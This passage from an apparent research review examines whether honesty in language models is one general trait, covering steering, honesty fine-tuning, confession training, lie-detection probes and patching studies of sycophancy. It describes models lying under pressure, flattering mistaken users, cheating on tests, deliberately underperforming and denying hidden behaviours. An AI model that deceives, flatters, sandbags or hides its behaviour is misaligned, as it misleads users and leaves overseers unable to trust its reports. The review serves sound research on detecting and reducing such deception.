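| Version of Llama 3.3 70B | MASK honesty | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained on risky financial advice | 46.2% | 40.7% |
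| The same, with steer-to-target | 79.4% | 24.2% |
| The same, with steer-to-mirror | 74.6% | 20.8% |

Steering made the damaged model more honest than the original on MASK, but reduced its misaligned answers by only 40% to 50%. The drop suggests that honesty and general good behaviour overlap inside the model, but if they were the same thing, we would expect the misaligned answers to have nearly disappeared. The result comes from only one model, and steering strong enough to push honesty above its normal level may have effects that ordinary training doesn't.

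A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the effect of steering can depend on how many of them are steered. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) tested seven open models on MASK. Steering Qwen2.5 7B at just one layer lowered its honesty from 27.0% to 24.4%, while spreading the intervention smoothly over many layers raised it to 33.9%. Qwen2.5 14B scored 23.4% without steering, 20.9% with one layer steered and 30.1% with many. The spread-out method beat both one-layer steering and no steering in six of the seven models.

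A failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that a model has no general direction for honesty, because the researchers may have intervened in the wrong place. The successes that Góral and colleagues report show less about transfer than those of the other steering study, because the team used a quarter of MASK to choose its settings and tested honesty on no other benchmark.

### Training against lying directly

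*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, compares steering with other ways of making models honest. It describes the ideal as a truth serum, a method that makes any model truthful to the best of its knowledge. The researchers tested techniques in several settings where models make statements they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception and prompts that encourage honesty worked best.

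Fine-tuning raised honesty from 27% to 65% across five settings, according to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary from the education site DAIR.AI Academy. The training examples were general rather than tailored to each setting, so this is evidence that teaching honesty can reduce other kinds of lies. The evidence is also more specific to honesty than that from OpenAI's experiment, which rewarded fifteen traits. But the models still fell well short of full honesty, so general training evidently doesn't remove every reason to lie.

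Many such tests use models that researchers have deliberately trained to lie, which makes the results harder to interpret. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that researchers often can't show that existing models of this kind believe the opposite of what they say. If a model has come to believe the false answer, training that restores the true answer corrects a mistake instead of making the model more honest. Cooney and colleagues built 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals what they believe, so researchers can tell a lie from a mistake.

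Even a verified lie may be easy to remove if a short round of training put it there. Casademunt and colleagues (2026) instead studied models from Chinese developers, who train them to censor politically sensitive subjects. The Qwen3 models often give false answers about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, which indicates that they have learned the facts. Because the training targeted particular subjects, these lies resemble the specialised habits of the context-specific account, which makes them a useful test of general honesty training. If a model trained to be candid about its own mistakes also became candid about Tiananmen, the censored answers would have to depend on something more general than the subject.

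### Honest confessions after dishonest answers

A developer could also train a model to report honestly on its answers afterwards, without trying to change the answers themselves. Suppose one grader rewards a program for passing its tests, and another rewards the model only for accurately reporting how it wrote the program. A model that cheats and admits it would get full marks from both. As long as the admission doesn't lower the first mark, the model has no reason to lie in the report or to stop cheating.

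The rate of undisclosed lies would then be

P(undisclosed lie) = P(lie in the answer) × [1 − P(confession after a lie)]

Suppose one model lies in 40% of its answers and confesses to 90% of those lies, while another lies in only 10% of its answers but never confesses. The first leaves 4% of its answers as undisclosed lies, and the second leaves 10%. The first model would be better for someone who reads every confession along with the answers, but much worse for someone who reads only the answers.

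Models can already identify some of their own lies. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* found that models trained to lie could still pick out their false statements when asked separately. They rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true statement 82% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On MASK, GPT-4o similarly disowned many of its false statements when a follow-up question drew it out of its persona. The same model can therefore give a dishonest answer and an honest report within a short time.

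Detecting a lie isn't quite the same as confessing to one, though, because a model that knows the facts can recognise a false sentence without connecting it to anything it did. The follow-up questions also gave the models little reason to keep lying. A confession is a better test of honesty when admitting the truth has bad consequences, such as a lower mark or a user's anger.

The steering study comes closer to that situation. It used AuditBench, a set of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator questioned these models and used other tools to work out what they were hiding. It succeeded in about 42% to 44% of cases without steering and about 83% to 91% with it. Steering therefore seems to make models more forthcoming about habits they have learned to conceal. The experiment didn't measure whether the hidden behaviour became less common, so it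 doesn't show whether more candid models also behave better.

The two accounts predict different effects from training for confessions alone. On the persona account, rewarding confessions should favour characters who are open about their faults, and most such characters would probably also lie less in their main answers. On the context-specific account, the model would learn to be honest in its reports, but its main answers would not change. Researchers could test this by rewarding one copy of a model for honest reports and another for equally long reports unrelated to honesty. They could compare how often the two copies lie in their main answers, including on tasks where nobody asks for a report.

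## Whether different kinds of lie share internal machinery

Training a model to confess can show whether its reports become more honest, but not whether its lies and its reports depend on the same internal processes. Researchers study that question by examining the model's internal activity. They have found signals that distinguish true from false statements across many subjects, and components that respond both to flattery and to other falsehoods. But an honest model needs such signals too, so finding that different kinds of lie share them is weak evidence of a shared disposition to lie.

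### Testing a probe on a new kind of falsehood

At each layer, a language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.3 70B uses 8,192 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₈₁₉₂a₈₁₉₂ + b

Researchers record the activations for statements they know to be true or false, then choose the weights (w) and the constant (b) so that false statements score higher. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. To test whether another kind of falsehood involves the same direction, researchers keep the weights fixed and apply the probe to new examples. They usually report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen falsehood scores higher than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score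 falsehoods lower than truths.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. They also built two sets of unusual lies. For flattering lies, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after an invented expert had stated an answer. They counted a response as a lie if the model dropped its own answer for the expert's. They matched each lie with a case in which the same expert favoured the answer the model had already given. Because the model agreed with the expert in both cases, a probe could not succeed just by detecting agreement.

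The other set begins with a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user now expects falsehoods, a true statement counts as the lie.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Facts about the world | 0.99 |
| Any of the five types of truth | Flattering lies or inverted expectations | about 0.55 |
| Flattering lies | Definitions | 0.60 |
| Inverted expectations | The five types of truth | about 0.28 |

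Every probe scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on, so the low scores come from the change of subject. The truth probes also worked on most of the existing deception tests the researchers tried, which covered insider trading, deliberate underperformance and lying in role-play.

The failure on inverted expectations has little bearing on honesty, because a model that states a truth it believes is not lying by the definition used here. The score of 0.28 suggests that the probe had partly learned to recognise literal truth, but with the labels reversed.

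The failure on flattery matters more, though some of these answers may not have been lies either. A physics professor's opinion is evidence about a physics question, and a model that changes its mind because of that evidence is being honest. Llama switched to the expert's answer in only 8.5% of cases, more often when it was less sure of its own. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions where the model had given its original answer a probability above 0.5. But a model that is 60% sure could still reasonably defer to an expert. If Llama had come to believe the expert, there would have been no lie for a falsehood probe to detect.

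### A general direction and what it proves

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They conclude that the model has general directions for truth, which training on a single dataset fails to find. After removing these general directions from the activations, they still found others that worked for one kind of truth and were close to chance on the rest. They hypothesise that directions of every degree of generality coexist in the model.

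But a probe can work on every set without detecting anything the sets have in common. Suppose that factual falsehoods raise one activation by 3 units and leave a second unchanged, while flattering lies raise only the second. Each activation also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. If scores follow a normal distribution, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the gap between the average scores in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. A probe that reads the first activation scores 0.98 on factual falsehoods and 0.50 on flattery. A probe that adds the two activations scores 0.93 on both, although the two kinds of falsehood share nothing. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that the general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

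With slightly different settings, the researchers found that probes trained on four of the types of truth (all but ethics) detected flattering lies in Llama 70B with an AUROC of 0.74 before assistant training and 0.62 after. For Llama 8B, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Assistant training therefore seems to move flattery further from other falsehoods inside the model, as one would expect if it taught flattery as a separate habit. The evidence is weaker for two Qwen models, which showed the change only when the researchers put a stronger penalty on large weights.

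### Testing what a component does

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether a component affects behaviour, researchers have to change it. They can silence it and see whether the answers change, or they can copy its activity from one run into another, which is called patching. In one run, for instance, the user states a right answer, and in the other a wrong one. If copying a component's activity from the first run into the second moves the model's answer towards its answer in the first, the component influences the answer. The size of the effect is

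share restored = (patched − second run) / (first run − second run)

where each term measures how strongly the model favours one answer over the other.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, applied such tests to attention heads, small components that move information between words. In the flattery task, a user answers a trivia question and asks whether the answer is correct. Pandey measured how much each head's output differed between cases where the user was right and cases where the user was wrong. A second task asks the model whether a statement is true or false. Pandey calls the contrast between true and false statements "factual lying", though the task doesn't require the model to lie. In the third task, one prompt tells the model to lie and supplies the wrong answer, while the other tells it to answer truthfully.

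Pandey compared the first two tasks in twelve models and found that they shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. Only seven models did the task with instructed lies:

| Model | Top heads shared by flattery and true-or-false judgements | Top heads shared by flattery and instructed lying | Rank correlation, flattery and instructed lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0.74 |
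| Gemma 2 9B | 16 of 26 | 7 of 26 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25 of 34 | 25 of 34 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 0.85 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23 of 32 | 20 of 32 | 0.93 |
| Phi-4 | 16 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51 of 72 | 26 of 72 | 0.87 |

If the rankings were unrelated, they would share only about one top head, so the overlap is greater than chance. But in six of the seven models, flattery shares fewer top heads with instructed lying than with judging whether a statement is true. The rank correlations cover all of a model's heads, including hundreds that hardly respond to either task, so they can be high even when the heads that matter most differ greatly. In Phi-4, for example, the correlation is 0.89, but the tasks share only a quarter of their top heads.

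Some overlap also comes from heads that are active in almost any task. In Gemma 2 2B, flattery shared 6 of its top 15 heads with instructed lying and 5 with a task that did not involve correctness.

The patching results are stronger. In Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4, Pandey traced activity from one head to another and found that the effects of these connections correlated above 0.97 across the three tasks. In Phi-4, patching the shared heads restored 90% to 102% of the difference in all three tasks. But when Pandey patched heads one at a time in three small models and ranked them by effect, flattery and true-or-false judgements shared 10 of the top 15 heads in one model, 11 in another, and only 3 in Llama 3.1 8B.

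Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B made it agree with mistaken users 81% of the time, up from 28%, but barely changed its accuracy on true-or-false questions, which went from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently help this model resist mistaken users, but it can judge statements without them. Qwen3 8B originally agreed with every mistaken user, and silencing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points, so the same kind of component can reduce agreement with mistaken users in one model and increase it in another.

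### How heads can be shared when probes fail

A head's importance in Pandey's ranking depends on the size of its response, not its direction. Suppose a head adds (3, 1) to two of the model's activations when a user is wrong and (1, 3) when a statement is false. Both responses have length √10, so the head is equally important in both tasks. But the cosine between them is only 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. A probe trained on one response would partly miss the other. Pandey found average cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 between the top heads' responses to flattery and to false statements, so the two tasks share heads more than they share directions.

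Probes trained on Pandey's flattery task also transferred to false statements better than those of Ying and colleagues, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey attributes this to ordinary probes learning task-specific features along with the common signal, whereas a direction computed as the difference between two averages keeps mainly the common signal. This may be right, but Pandey describes the probe behind these figures in one place as a difference of averages and in another as an ordinary probe trained on the full activations. If the second description is correct, the explanation doesn't account for the better transfer.

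A simpler reason is that the two studies measured different things. Pandey trained a probe to detect whether the user is wrong, using activity from before the model replies. Ying and colleagues trained their flattery probe to detect whether the model's reply departs from its earlier answer. A mistaken user and a false statement both present the model with a falsehood, so a signal for one should also work for the other, even if the model never lies.

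Flattery is also more than one behaviour, according to *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025). The paper separates agreement with a user's false claim from agreement with a true one, and both from praise such as "You are fantastic". This conclusion is compatible with Pandey's, because Pandey tested agreement about facts but not praise.

Pandey found that agreement about opinions uses many of the same attention heads as factual flattery, but that the directions for the two are almost at right angles, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. A model that agrees that pineapple belongs on pizza has no false statement to detect. Praise can be closer to lying, because a model could know that its praise is false. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of the user's work.

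### Lies with and without an instruction

Researchers often study lies that they told a model to tell, so a probe can easily learn to detect something other than deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its probes may detect traces of the prompt instead. The same doubt applies to *Rift* (2026), where a probe trained on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German perfectly. The models had been told to lie in every case, and they were small.

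*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed lies with lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on its own. In both conditions, the system prompt supplied a fact and the user asked about it. In the instructed condition, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. In the spontaneous condition, the prompt instead gave the model an incentive to deceive, and an LLM judge decided whether the answer was deceptive.

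Probes trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed lies detected spontaneous ones with an AUROC of at most 0.918, compared with 0.981 for probes trained and tested on spontaneous lies. The instructed and spontaneous directions had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, where chance would give about 0.01. However, a probe trained on instructed lies was much worse at telling the kinds of deception apart, correctly labelling only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

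Luikham then steered the model with these directions. Subtracting the direction for instructed fabrication turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 35% for random directions. Adding it raised the average fabrication score on the spontaneous prompts from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100. This is better evidence of shared machinery than probe transfer alone, because a direction found in one kind of lie changed how often the model told another. The evidence comes from a single model and artificial scenarios, and the 97% figure is based on few cases because the model rarely fabricated on its own.

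### Models that verifiably lie

Testing a lie detector reliably requires good examples of lying. Cooney and colleagues based their doubts about existing models trained to lie on a survey of seven families of these models. One model was supposed to secretly believe that its user was female, but in new situations it assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that have hidden behaviours, such as inventing academic citations or deliberately doing badly in mathematics, and deny them when asked. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning and also tested whether some models acted on their beliefs in new tasks. For example, a model that believes its user is female should choose feminine endings when translating a sentence into French. Across such tasks, the models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of cases when built from one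 base model and 78% when built from the other.

Cooney and colleagues then compared how well several detectors worked on these models and on models that had simply received a prompt to lie about trivia. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the median scores:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained lies |
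|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe read as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fall is large by either measure, but balanced accuracy makes it look worse for the first probe. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, which the researchers set so that only 1% of ordinary answers would count as lies. An AUROC of 0.75 means that lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, even though few lies crossed the threshold.

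The detectors also seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers used prompts instead of training to give models a secret belief about the user's gender, the first probe and the classifier still did badly, apparently because denying a secret is too different from lying about trivia. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, so its decline probably comes from the training. Fine-tuning changes a model's internal activity whatever it teaches. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) found that probes could recognise fine-tuned models almost perfectly whether the training answers were right or wrong.

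A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but Cooney and colleagues had selected these examples because the reasoning revealed the belief. Any test set of verified lies has a similar selection problem, since researchers must find a model's true belief somewhere to prove that it is lying, and this leaves out the best-hidden lies.

The lies may share a mechanism despite the poor transfer, because a single-layer probe could miss one that is spread over several layers. But nobody has yet found a signal that reliably identifies every kind of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a similar failure on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers. On the part built from questions about hazardous knowledge, only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies.

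### Knowing a statement is false and being willing to say it

A model that rejects a user's mistake has to notice it first, and so does one that notices it and agrees anyway. A simple formula shows how a signal of falsehood can be common to every lie without making the model equally willing to tell them:

P(falsehood) = σ(pull − weight × signal)

The pull is the pressure to say something false, the signal is how strongly the model registers that it is false, and the weight is how much the signal reduces the model's chance of saying it in that situation. Suppose the pull is 1, the signal 2 and the weight 1, both when a user wants agreement with a false claim and when an official wants a false press statement. The model then says something false 27% of the time in both situations. If training raises the weight to 2 only for agreeing with users, the rate of false agreement falls to 5%, while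 the rate of false press statements stays at 27%. A probe for the signal would give the same reading before and after this training.

Silencing the signal in the original model would raise both rates to 73%. That result would show that both kinds of lie depend on the same component, even though training can change either one alone. Honesty would be a single trait in this model only if the weights were similar across situations, or at least changed together.

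Pandey's comparison of two versions of Llama 70B resembles the flattery example. Meta's later training cut agreement with wrong users from 39% to 3.5%, but flattery and true-or-false judgements still shared 51 of their top 72 heads, compared with 57 before. Pandey also trained two smaller models against flattery. Flattery fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other, while the AUROC of a probe trained on flattery and tested on false statements changed by less than 0.03. The signal changed little even though the models flattered less. Pandey did not measure how often the retrained models lied in other ways, so the results don't show whether the weight changed only for flattery.

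Steering provides some evidence that different kinds of lie share an underlying willingness to lie. Luikham's directions also changed a different kind of lying, as did the earlier direction for admitting mistakes. But both results may partly reflect how a model handles instructions to deceive.

A probe that detected willingness to lie should also work before the model starts to answer. Luikham's probes for spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.98 during the answer but only 0.60 at the last word of the prompt. Yet the directions that worked best for steering came from that same last word, so the activity there can influence lying even though a simple probe can barely predict lies from it.

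Another approach is to look for the character the model is playing. *The Geometry of Lies* describes a monitor that Mahadik and Skapars built from the difference between a model's activity when it plays eight deceptive characters and when it plays seven honest ones. This monitor is closer to what the persona account predicts than a probe for false statements is. To test the account, researchers could run the monitor before each answer and check whether its output predicts both flattery and false reports of finished work, including in models trained against only one of them.
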